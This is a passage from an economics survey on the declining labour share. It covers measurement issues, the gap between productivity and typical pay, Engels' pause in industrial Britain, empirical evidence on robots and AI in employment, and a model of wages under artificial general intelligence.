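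The income of the self-employed is the hardest part of the labour share to measure. A taxi driver who owns the car earns money both for driving and for supplying the car, and tax records don't separate the two. BLS assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour for their labour as employees in the same sector. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this made their estimated labour income larger than their total income, which implies that their vehicles, shops and tools earned a negative return. The assumption overstated the labour share in those years and so makes the later fall look larger. Giandrea and Sprague cite an estimate that about a third of the fall comes from this assumption.

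Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, calculated the American share in six ways. The table gives the trend in percentage points.

| Measure of the US labour share | Change, 1946–2022 | Change per decade, 1996–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, assuming the self-employed have the same labour share as other businesses | −6.5 | −1.8 |
| Whole economy, assuming the self-employed earn employees' hourly pay (closest to BLS) | −9.3 | −2.3 |
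| Without housing | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| Without government | −8.4 | −2.0 |
| With an estimated return on government's assets | −5.1 | −2.3 |
| Corporations only | −7.2 | −3.3 |

Changing the assumption about the self-employed removes 30% of the postwar fall in the labour share, close to the third that Giandrea and Sprague cite. Leaving out housing also makes the fall smaller. Almost all the income from housing goes to owners, so the national labour share falls as housing becomes a larger part of the economy, even if no employer changes what it pays. This affects the BLS share less because it leaves out owner-occupied homes.

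None of these corrections removes the fall since the mid-1990s. The fall is largest among corporations, where neither self-employment nor housing can distort the result. Karabarbounis also found that labour's share fell in 16 of 20 American industries between 1987 and 2021, by about 12 percentage points in manufacturing and 14 in wholesale trade. Almost all of the national decline happened within industries, so the growth of industries where that share is low can't explain it.

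### Depreciation, software, share options and customs duties

Depreciation is a growing part of output because firms own more computers and software, which lose value quickly. Giandrea and Sprague think output after depreciation is the better measure for judging how far workers share in what people can consume. But Karabarbounis prefers output before depreciation, partly because statisticians have to estimate depreciation.

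Depreciation can account for only part of the decline in labour's share of American output. If it took 15% of business output in 2000, it would have to take 30% today for labour's share of the remainder to have stayed constant. In 2019 it was 16% of GDP.

The labour share also depends on how statisticians count software and research. Suppose a company sells \$100 million of services and pays its staff \$60 million, including \$10 million to programmers who write software for the company's own use. If statisticians treat the programmers' pay as a running cost, output is \$100 million and the labour share is 60%. If they treat the software as an investment, they add \$10 million to output, and the labour share falls to 54.5% although nobody's pay has changed. American statisticians began counting software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013, and revised earlier figures to match.

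Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng calculated in 2020 that counting software and research as investment accounts for the entire decline in the US labour share over about 90 years. Karabarbounis thinks the statisticians are right to count them this way, because software and research earn their owners income in later years. Leaving investment out of output can also mislead. If firms invested less and paid larger dividends, labour's share of the remaining output would fall, although workers would be producing and earning the same as before.

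Whether we count software as output affects only the output we compare wages with, not the wages themselves. If we don't count it, output per hour has also grown more slowly than in the official figures, and workers have missed out on less. But owners do receive the returns on software, so the official measure seems better for working out who gains from automation.

Pay in company shares has the opposite effect. BLS counts most stock options when employees use them, but not every gain employees make on shares. Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan argued in 2023 that such income has grown greatly since the 1980s and that leaving it out exaggerates the decline. This income goes mostly to highly skilled employees, so counting it would raise average pay much more than typical pay.

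Customs duties may have distorted the most recent figures, because they are part of the price of output but go to the government. If businesses produce \$100 of output and pay workers \$54, and new duties then raise its price to \$101, the labour share falls from 54% to 53.5%, although workers and owners split the other \$100 as before.

Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, subtracts production taxes, including duties, from output before calculating labour's share. On this measure, the share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and hasn't fallen since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

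Prakken's correction does not remove the earlier decline, and it may not account for the latest one. His figures stop in the first quarter of 2026, when the BLS share was 53.7%, and the share has since fallen by a full percentage point. Duties would also not explain why profits are rising so fast. BLS reports that profits per unit of output in nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%.

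### Other countries

The labour share has fallen in most large economies since the mid-twentieth century, but less consistently than in the United States. Karabarbounis finds that it fell in 13 of the 16 largest, including China, India, Germany and Japan, and rose in Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom. Among 27 countries with data from 1980 to 2019, the median fall was 6.7 percentage points. Among 57 countries from 1995 to 2019, it was only 2.5 points, and the share rose in at least a quarter of them.

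The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2024 that workers received 52.3% of world income, 1.6 percentage points less than in 2004. About two fifths of that drop came during the pandemic. In the eleven European and Asian countries that Autor and Kausik studied, workers' share rose slightly on average after 1995.

Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon found no general decline in the labour share in advanced economies, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019). They corrected for self-employment, income from housing, and the choice of start and end dates. Many countries' shares peaked in the 1970s, so a study that starts then is likely to find a fall. Karabarbounis responds to such arguments that so many different countries are unlikely to have had the same changes in housing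 or industry mix.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Much of the worldwide decline that Karabarbounis measures came before the mid-1990s, and his sample includes emerging economies. Cette and colleagues call the fall in the United States after 2000 a puzzle. Firms in all rich countries can buy much the same machines and software, so technology alone probably doesn't explain the American fall.

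### Three gaps between productivity and typical pay

The labour share concerns average pay in terms of what businesses produce. To get from there to what a typical worker can buy, we need two more steps:

$$\frac{w_m}{P_C} = \frac{w_m}{\bar w} \times \frac{P_Y}{P_C} \times \lambda \times \frac{Y}{L}$$

Here $w_m$ is a typical worker's hourly pay in dollars and $\bar w$ is the average. $P_C$ is the price of what consumers buy, and $P_Y$ is the price of what the economy produces. Typical pay falls behind output per hour if the highest earners' pay rises faster than everyone else's, if consumer prices rise faster than output prices, or if the labour share $\lambda$ falls.

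Over long periods, consumer prices have risen faster than output prices in the United States. Output includes computers and other equipment that has become much cheaper, while households spend a lot on rent and medical care. But output prices can also rise faster than consumer prices. According to figures BLS published in September 2026, hourly pay in American business rose by 3.5% over the year to the second quarter, consumer prices by about 3.8% and output prices by 4.7%. Pay therefore bought 0.3% fewer consumer goods and services and 1.1% less output. Output per hour rose by 2.1%, so pay measured against consumer prices fell about 2.4 percentage points behind productivity. The labour share fell by about 3%, which more than accounts for that shortfall, and the slower rise in consumer prices offset a little of the effect.

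The best-known comparison of productivity with typical pay comes from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank that favours stronger unions and higher minimum wages. EPI measures typical pay as the average wages and benefits of production and nonsupervisory workers, who are about 80% of private-sector employees, and productivity as output per hour in the whole economy after subtracting depreciation. The growth rates below are calculated from the first-quarter figures in EPI's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026).

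| Period | Output per hour, yearly growth | Typical hourly pay, yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1979 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 1979–2000 | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 2000–2026 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

From 1979 to 2026, output per hour rose by 89% and typical pay by 31%. Typical pay would be about 45% higher today if it had kept up.

Typical pay did not grow between 1979 and 2000, mainly because pay at the top grew much faster than pay in the middle. The labour share hardly moved in those years. Since 2000 the labour share has fallen quickly, but typical pay has grown by 1% a year. On the BLS measure, the falling labour share could account for the whole gap between productivity and typical pay since 2000. On Karabarbounis' measure for the whole economy, it accounts for slightly less than half, and inequality among workers accounts for most of the rest.

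EPI attributes the entire gap it finds between pay and productivity to inequality, either among employees or between workers and owners. This is partly because it treats productivity as potential growth in consumption, which leaves out the difference between consumer and output prices. In the 2015 briefing paper on which its method rests, EPI included that difference and found that inequality explained more than two thirds of the gap between 1973 and 2014, and more than 80% after 2000.

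Some economists object to comparing typical pay with average output. Average output per worker may have risen mainly because the best-paid workers now produce more, in which case slow pay growth in the middle doesn't mean that employers pay those workers less than their work is worth. *The Link Between Wages and Productivity Is Strong* (2019) accepts that the typical worker is a natural choice for the comparison, but points out that there are several sensible ways to define wages and that it isn't clear which is best. EPI answers that typical workers are better educated and more experienced than they used to be, so their own productivity has probably risen too. Neither side can observe what an individual worker produces in most jobs, so this part of the dispute is hard to settle. It matters less for living standards, because a low wage buys the same amount whatever the reason for it.

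EPI argues that pay fell behind productivity because, from the late 1970s, American governments tolerated higher unemployment to control inflation, let the minimum wage lag, failed to protect unions, cut taxes on high incomes and deregulated industries. The timing fits, but many other things changed at about the same time, and comparing the trends in pay and productivity can't separate their effects.

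### Does faster productivity growth still raise pay?

A gap between two levels doesn't prove that productivity has stopped helping workers. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, tested this directly. They asked whether pay grew faster in years when productivity grew faster:

$$\text{pay growth} = a + \beta \times \text{productivity growth}$$

with averages over three years and an adjustment for unemployment. If $\beta$ is 1, an extra percentage point of productivity growth brings an extra point of pay growth. If it is 0, workers gain nothing from it. The constant $a$ captures everything else that pushes pay up or down, so pay can lag every year even when $\beta$ is 1.

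For the United States between 1973 and 2016, they estimated $\beta$ at 0.7 to 1 for both average and median pay, and at 0.4 to 0.7 for production and nonsupervisory workers. In their summary on the economics website VoxEU, they conclude that productivity growth pushed typical pay up while other forces pushed it down. Without that growth, typical workers would probably have done considerably worse.

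In EPI's figures for the three periods, typical pay grew fastest when productivity grew fastest, and did not grow at all when productivity grew slowest. This is consistent with the yearly estimates, though three periods are weak evidence.

If productivity had grown one percentage point faster every year since 1979, an estimate of 0.4 to 0.7 implies that production workers' pay would now be 21 to 39% higher. Closing EPI's gap entirely would have raised it by 45%. Faster growth and a fairer division of it both matter, and faster growth would have raised pay substantially even without a fairer division.

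In its reply, EPI complained that Stansbury and Summers, and especially the press, blurred the difference between average and typical pay. It considers productivity growth necessary but not sufficient for higher pay. Stansbury and Summers don't really deny this, and both sides accept that something other than slow productivity growth has held typical pay down. They differ over emphasis, and EPI worries that governments will pursue growth and ignore distribution.

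Jacob Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers later compared the United States with Canada. The *Editors' Overview* (2021) of the *International Productivity Monitor* introduces their study as the first article in a symposium on productivity and pay. The article distinguishes divergence, where the levels of pay and productivity drift apart, from delinkage, where faster productivity growth no longer raises pay. Both countries had divergence, but pay still responded to productivity in both, somewhat more strongly in the United States.

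These estimates cover productivity growth from every source, not just automation. Because automation can lower the labour share, an extra point of productivity growth from automation may raise workers' pay by less than the past average.

### Engels' pause

Early industrial Britain is the usual example of a long delay between new machines and higher wages. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) named the period after him and compared output per worker with real wages.

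| Period | Output per worker | Average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

In Allen's figures, labour's share of British income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, and recovered by 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to more than 40%, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

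Allen explains both phases with one model. New technology raised the demand for capital when capital was scarce, so profits rose. Owners, who did the saving, invested their profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages grew in line with output per worker. Similarly, in the economy of a hundred tasks, wages gain reliably only after the stock of machines has grown. If Allen is right, this process took about sixty years in Britain.

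Other historians have blamed failed harvests, trade disruption from the Napoleonic Wars, and the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive by taxing imported grain until 1846. Allen thinks these were incidental because the model reproduces the pattern without them.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the pattern itself. He recalculated Allen's 46% as 39% using the same method, then used newer estimates of British output and prices. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9%. Wages rose by 27.1% when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, and by 39.8% when adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced. Labour's share of income therefore hardly changed, at 61.0% in 1770, 59.2% in 1840 and 60.2% in 1860. Profits' share rose from 17.2% to 31.3% between 1770 and 1860, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 21.8%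 to 8.5%.

By Crafts' figures, about three quarters of the gap in 1840 came from the difference between consumer and output prices. British workers made cotton cloth, much of it for export, and its price fell much faster than their living costs. Allen had to use consumer prices to calculate labour's share because yearly figures for output prices didn't yet exist.

Other wage series show larger increases between 1780 and 1840. Crafts cites 46.5% from Gregory Clark and 35.0% from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series to the one Allen used.

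Crafts is probably right about the labour share. His figure for 1860 is close to an independent estimate of 57.8% for 1856, whereas Allen's is 44.4%. But even in Crafts' own table, pay grew slowly, and workers could buy only 14.3% more in 1830 than in 1770. He attributes most of this to slow growth in productivity, which had risen by only 24.7%. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, because early engines burned too much coal to be worth using widely.

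These figures are per worker, not per hour, and people were working longer. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth used court witnesses' accounts of their daily routines to estimate that yearly working hours rose by a fifth or more between 1760 and 1830. If so, British workers' hourly pay may not have risen in that time, and they had less leisure.

Some workers also lost far more than the average suggests. Handloom weavers prospered when machines made yarn cheap, and their weekly money wages peaked at 276 pence in 1805. By 1830 power looms had cut those wages to 75 pence, the same as in 1770. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850, so the general rise in wages after 1840 came too late for most of them.

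Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, sees a second pause in average real wage growth in Britain and the United States since about 1970, while output per worker has grown and inequality has risen. Typical American pay fits that description until the late 1990s. Since 2000 it has grown by about 1% a year, much faster than British wages grew from 1770 to 1830 and about as fast as they grew from 1830 to 1860.

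## What automation itself has done to jobs and pay

American workers' share of output has fallen quickly since about 2000, and automation is only one possible cause. Over the same years, equipment became cheaper, a few large firms came to dominate many industries, imports grew and unions lost members. The cause matters for living standards because a fall caused by market power brings no extra output to make up for it.

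### Rival explanations of the falling labour share

In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated that labour's share of income had fallen by about 5 percentage points worldwide since about 1980. They attributed about half of this fall to cheaper capital goods, especially computers, and found that labour's share fell further in countries where equipment prices fell more.

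The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In a competitive economy where $\sigma$ is constant, capital's share of output is

$$s_K \propto r^{\,1-\sigma}$$

where $r$ is the price of hiring capital relative to the price of output. Suppose the labour share starts at 60% and capital becomes 25% cheaper. With Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of $\sigma$, about 1.25, the labour share falls to 57%. With Autor and Kausik's estimate of 0.92, it rises to 61%. Many economists put $\sigma$ below 1, and then cheaper equipment can lower the share only by taking over people's tasks, which is automation.

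In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues found from US census data that labour's share fell most in industries where sales became most concentrated in a few firms. Most of the fall came from sales moving to firms that already paid out little of their output in wages. Suppose two firms each make half of an industry's output, and one pays 70% of its output to workers while the other pays 40%. The industry's labour share is 55%. If the second firm grows to 70% of the industry's output, the labour share drops to 49%, even though neither firm has changed the share it pays to workers.

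Dominant firms may have grown because they automated. In 2020, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms and found that the 598 that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015 employed a fifth of all workers in the sample. The adopters produced more, hired more and paid out a smaller share of output in wages. They also took business from competitors, so employment in their industries as a whole fell.

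Simcha Barkai's evidence from 2020 fits market power better than automation. If automation had shifted income from workers to capital, payments for the use of capital should have risen. Barkai estimated what American corporations needed to pay for their capital and found that this had also fallen as a share of output since the 1980s. Pure profit, the income left after paying for labour and capital, had risen. But the result depends on an estimate of the return investors require, and some of the profit may be a return on know-how and brands that the accounts leave out.

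Trade is another possible cause of the fall in labour's share. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated in 2013 that rising exposure to imports could explain 3.3 points of the 3.9-percentage-point fall in the American payroll share over 25 years. They suspected that firms had moved the most labour-intensive stages of production abroad. But labour's share has fallen at least as much in wholesale trade, which faces little foreign competition, as in manufacturing.

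Stansbury and Summers argued in 2020 that workers had lost bargaining power. They estimated that the extra pay people get from belonging to a union, or from working for a large firm or in a high-paying industry, fell from about 12% of the output of nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s. That is enough to explain the whole decline in the labour share. The timing fits less well, because union membership among private-sector employees had already dropped from about 17% in 1983 to 9% in 2000, when the labour share was still nearly where it had been in the 1970s. Membership has fallen only to about 6% since.

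Together these estimates add up to far more than the whole decline, because they cover different years and different measures of the share, and the causes overlap. For example, a company that can automate a plant or move it abroad also has more bargaining power with a union. Automation has probably contributed, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots, specialised machinery and software accounted for nearly half of the differences between American industries in how far the labour share fell. But a comparison between industries doesn't establish that automation caused half of the national decline.

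### Automation and unequal wages

The evidence is stronger for relative pay. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and place of birth, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over between 1980 and 2016. The estimate was high for groups whose members had done routine jobs in industries that later automated quickly, as many men without a college degree had. These groups' wages fell behind those of other groups, and this relative decline accounts for 50 to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure. The relationship hardly changed when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for market power and the decline of unions.

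The comparison shows which groups lost ground to others, but not whether anybody became poorer, because a rise in everyone's pay would leave the differences between groups unchanged. To estimate changes in absolute pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of the whole economy. In it, automation lowered the real wages of men who hadn't finished high school by 8.8% and those of comparable women by 2.3%, and raised productivity only modestly.

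That result concerns typical and low pay, and average pay may still have risen. It is also compatible with automation having a fairly small effect on the labour share, because a machine that takes over one group's work can lower that group's wages a good deal while moving little income from workers in general to owners.

### Robots and local jobs

Industrial robots are the best-studied form of automation because the robot industry's trade federation counts them. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They multiplied the robots each industry installed by that industry's earlier share of local jobs, so an area full of car plants counted as heavily exposed. An industry might buy robots because its sales are booming, so they used only the part of American adoption that matched adoption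 in Europe. Areas that later received many robots hadn't been doing any worse than others before 1990.

One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the local population with a job by about 0.39 percentage points and local wages by 0.77%, relative to less exposed areas. The estimated national effects were about half as large, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%.

Local comparisons overstate the damage because cheaper goods benefit people everywhere. Suppose a country has ten areas with 100,000 jobs each, and robots eliminate 3,000 factory jobs in one of them. The factories' products become cheaper, so people across the country spend more on restaurants and repairs, which creates 500 jobs in every area. The factory area loses 2,500 jobs overall and the other nine gain 4,500 between them, so the country gains 2,000. But a researcher who compares areas sees only that the factory area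 has fallen 3% behind the rest. If the extra spending had created only 200 jobs per area, the researcher would see the same 3% gap, but the country would have lost 1,000 jobs.

The productivity gain from robots spreads through trade to every area, so comparing areas can't measure it, and estimating it requires a model. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which WITA's *Robots and jobs* outlines, weighs this gain against the jobs that robots displace. They estimate that the displacement is larger. Each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs nationally, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*, and the total was about 400,000 jobs, according to MIT Sloan. That is about 0.3% of American employment. By comparison, Acemoglu and other colleagues have estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

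These estimates cover jobs and average local wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo report only correlations for output and the labour share. Industries that adopted more robots produced more per worker and paid a smaller share of their output in wages.

In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or about 5% over the period. Robots also raised TFP and lowered the prices of what the industries made, which spreads the gain to people who live far from any robot. Total employment didn't fall significantly, although the least skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. The productivity gain doesn't show what happened to typical pay.

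*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner, used social security records to follow local areas and individual careers in Germany from 1994 to 2014. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but service firms in the same areas created as many new jobs. Workers already in the factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different and better job. Managers and technical specialists gained, while the losses fell mostly on young people, because the factories hired fewer of them. Some young people chose university over vocational training.

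Total employment therefore held up in Germany. But in a 2017 version of the study, Dauth and colleagues found that robots had raised output per worker without raising average wages, which lowers workers' share of output. German works councils, which give employees a say in dismissals, may explain why so few existing workers lost their jobs.

### Artificial intelligence and Danish pay

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They matched the answers to official monthly records and compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Two years after the release, the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every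 day or reported large benefits earned no more than the others.

About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the technology, such as checking its output, and the figure was 17% where employers promoted chatbots. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did typically moved into better-paid work, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. They were too few to affect average earnings, and some would probably have made such a move without a chatbot.

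This evidence is about average pay. The Danish records of firms' revenue ended in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't test whether output had risen or the labour share had fallen. Like the robot studies, their comparison also misses effects shared by users and non-users. If chatbots make accounting cheaper and all accountants have to lower their fees, both groups lose, but the difference between them stays at zero. The earnings data stop in December 2024, before companies widely used AI agents that can finish long programming tasks on their own.

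### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The most discussed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore have 19% fewer young workers than they would if young employment there had grown at the same rate as in the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

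Older workers show no such gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Departures didn't rise, so the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer young people. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. Young workers' employment held steady or grew in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Base pay, which leaves out bonuses and shares, hasn't diverged between exposed and other jobs. The study is about employment in one age group and contains almost nothing on output or the labour share.

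In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) dispute that AI caused the drop. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They point out that job advertisements in exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Technology and finance firms, which employ many of the exposed workers, are sensitive to borrowing costs.

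Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how an ordinary hiring slowdown can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and all hiring stops for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds are hired. Each older group also loses its oldest members, but workers from the group below replace them.

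Remote work is a newer possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same ones that AI can help with. Considered separately, high exposure to either one predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated the two together, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared.

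Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais similarly trace the rise in unemployment among young graduates to occupations that allow remote work, according to FlowingData's *Rise in remote work a factor in young worker unemployment* (2026). In those occupations, the unemployment rate for young graduates rose by almost a percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while the rate for older workers fell slightly.

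Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded to the interest-rate explanation in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Their August 2026 revision tests the rival causes together. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for each cause.

| Allowing for | Shortfall, percentage points | 95% range |
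|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Working from home | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of college graduates | 9 | −1 to 20 |
| Interest rates, working from home and college share | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Accounting for interest rates does not change the gap, which has kept widening long after rates peaked. Accounting for remote work removes only a sixth of it, which is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Schindler. But the two teams measured different things. A fall in juniors' share of new hires shows that firms prefer experienced recruits, whereas the payroll figures count how many young people have jobs.

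Education is the more serious problem. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education, about half the gap disappears and the rest could be chance. Perhaps something else has hurt young graduates, or perhaps AI is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. They warn that their figures don't prove causation, that the gap is smaller in national surveys, and that exposed and other occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT.

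In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning), David Deming suggests that remote work may have made junior office jobs easier to automate. He argues that the pandemic broke these jobs into separate written tasks, which a machine can do more easily than it can replace somebody at the next desk.

### A natural experiment with a coding assistant

Firms that adopt AI tend to be growing faster anyway, which makes it hard to isolate AI's effect by comparing them with firms that don't. To get round this, Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft, Dillon's employer. Each firm reviews its GitHub contract on a regular schedule, set before GitHub launched its AI assistant, Copilot, for businesses in January 2023. A review makes it easier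 to buy Copilot, so some firms adopted it earlier than others only because their reviews came sooner.

Firms that had been through a review a year earlier hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month than firms still waiting for one. Only some firms adopted because of the review, so the effect on those that did must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it at 29%, or about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Hiring of experienced engineers held steady, but firms became choosier, and the new recruits had about 1.3 more years of potential experience. Hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals didn't change, which suggests budget cuts at review time weren't the cause.

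Firms didn't dismiss more people, and the total number of technical staff hardly changed, because the missing hires amounted to less than 0.2% of the workforce each quarter. German firms responded to robots in a similar way. Technical hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7% to 1.8% of staff a month between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring.

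In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger also find that junior employment falls relative to senior employment in American firms that adopt AI, mainly through slower hiring. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard find the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs, but it is no larger in workplaces that encourage chatbots than in others. The tools differ, since Copilot writes code inside a programmer's editor and most Danish workplaces had only general chatbots. American firms that cut junior hiring may also have left more graduates for smaller employers to hire, which Raymond and Dillon's figures can't show.

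### How much the small effects exclude

Most studies of total employment find no clear effect of AI, but they could have missed a fairly large one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule*, start from surveys in which American workers used generative AI for 4 to 6% of their hours and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, each hour of AI use would have removed about 0.36 hours of employment. Meng and Chen recalculated a well-known null result from national survey data and found that it allowed for a loss of up to 0.39 hours, so it is consistent with cuts on that scale. The 0.39 figure depends on the assumption that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's measured exposure.

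The data don't exclude the worst case, in which firms produce the same as before with fewer people, but at present levels of use that would mean a loss of about 2% of jobs. Meng and Chen also found that young workers in exposed jobs fell behind in a similar way around the 2001 and 2008 recessions, long before generative AI.

Barr finds little sign so far that AI has changed wage growth or the distribution of income. Menaka Hampole and colleagues, whom Barr cites, find that AI replaces labour in particular tasks, but workers move to other tasks and firms expand elsewhere, so total employment barely changes. People who weren't hired can still lose a lot without average pay showing it, and Barr notes that those who enter a weak labour market often earn less for years.

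Evidence on output and profits is thinner. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues found in a survey of firms that many had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or revenue per worker. Tania Babina and colleagues found that American firms that invested more in AI in the 2010s grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by developing new products. Most of that growth was in firms that were already large. If generative AI has the same effect, it could lower the national labour share by moving sales to firms that pay out less of their income in wages, even if those firms keep hiring.

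## Whether human work stays scarce when machines can do most tasks

So far, robots and chatbots have taken over some tasks and left others to people. Wages can keep rising in such an economy because the remaining tasks need people, and the supply of workers is limited. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens when machines can do every task that growth depends on. He concludes that the labour share falls to zero, but workers as a group still earn at least as much as they would in a world without computers.

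### How compute takes the place of labour

Restrepo assumes that engineers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, including physical work, since computers can control machines. Even then, firms may not automate everything. If replacing one person takes a whole data centre, that person may keep the job for a long time.

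The model divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. As output grows, either the amount of this work or its price has to grow without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests that crafts, hospitality, customer support, and the work of judges and academic economists may be supplementary.

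Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If the amount of this work has to grow, a fixed number of people can't supply the increase, so machines have to. If its price rises instead, that price eventually exceeds the cost of the compute that could do the same work, and firms automate it.

This seems to contradict David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which two countries gain by specialising in what each does relatively best. By that logic, people could specialise in some of the bottlenecks and leave the rest to machines. But the amount of human work is fixed, so it would hold back growth as machine work increased. Restrepo adds that even in Ricardo's theory, a large enough country makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

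Once machines do all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth the compute that he or she saves. If replacing a worker with skill $s$ takes $a_s$ units of compute, employing that worker is like having $a_s$ more units. When all work is bottleneck work, output is therefore a sum:

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s a_s H_s\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the stock of compute, $H_s$ is the number of workers with skill $s$, and $A$ is the output from one more unit of compute. In most models, more capital makes each worker more productive. In this sum it doesn't, because adding to $Q$ leaves a worker's contribution unchanged. The wage is

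$$w_s = A \times a_s$$

People specialise in whichever of their tasks is hardest for computers, because that saves the most compute. Those who do supplementary work that firms leave to people earn less than $A \times a_s$, because if they earned more, firms would save money by replacing them.

Output then grows as fast as compute while wages stand still, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. If AGI also does research, output grows faster than compute:

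$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With compute growing 10% a year and $\beta = 2$, output grows 15% a year. In this version wages grow too, by 5% a year, because better technology makes a unit of compute, and therefore a worker, more productive. The labour share still falls to zero, but workers could become much richer.

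### Two kinds of work and 100 workers

Suppose output is the geometric mean of desk work and hands-on work, and 100 workers can each do either kind. A machine needs 1 unit of compute to do a unit of desk work and 4 to do a unit of hands-on work. The table leaves out technical progress other than automation.

| What machines can do | Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
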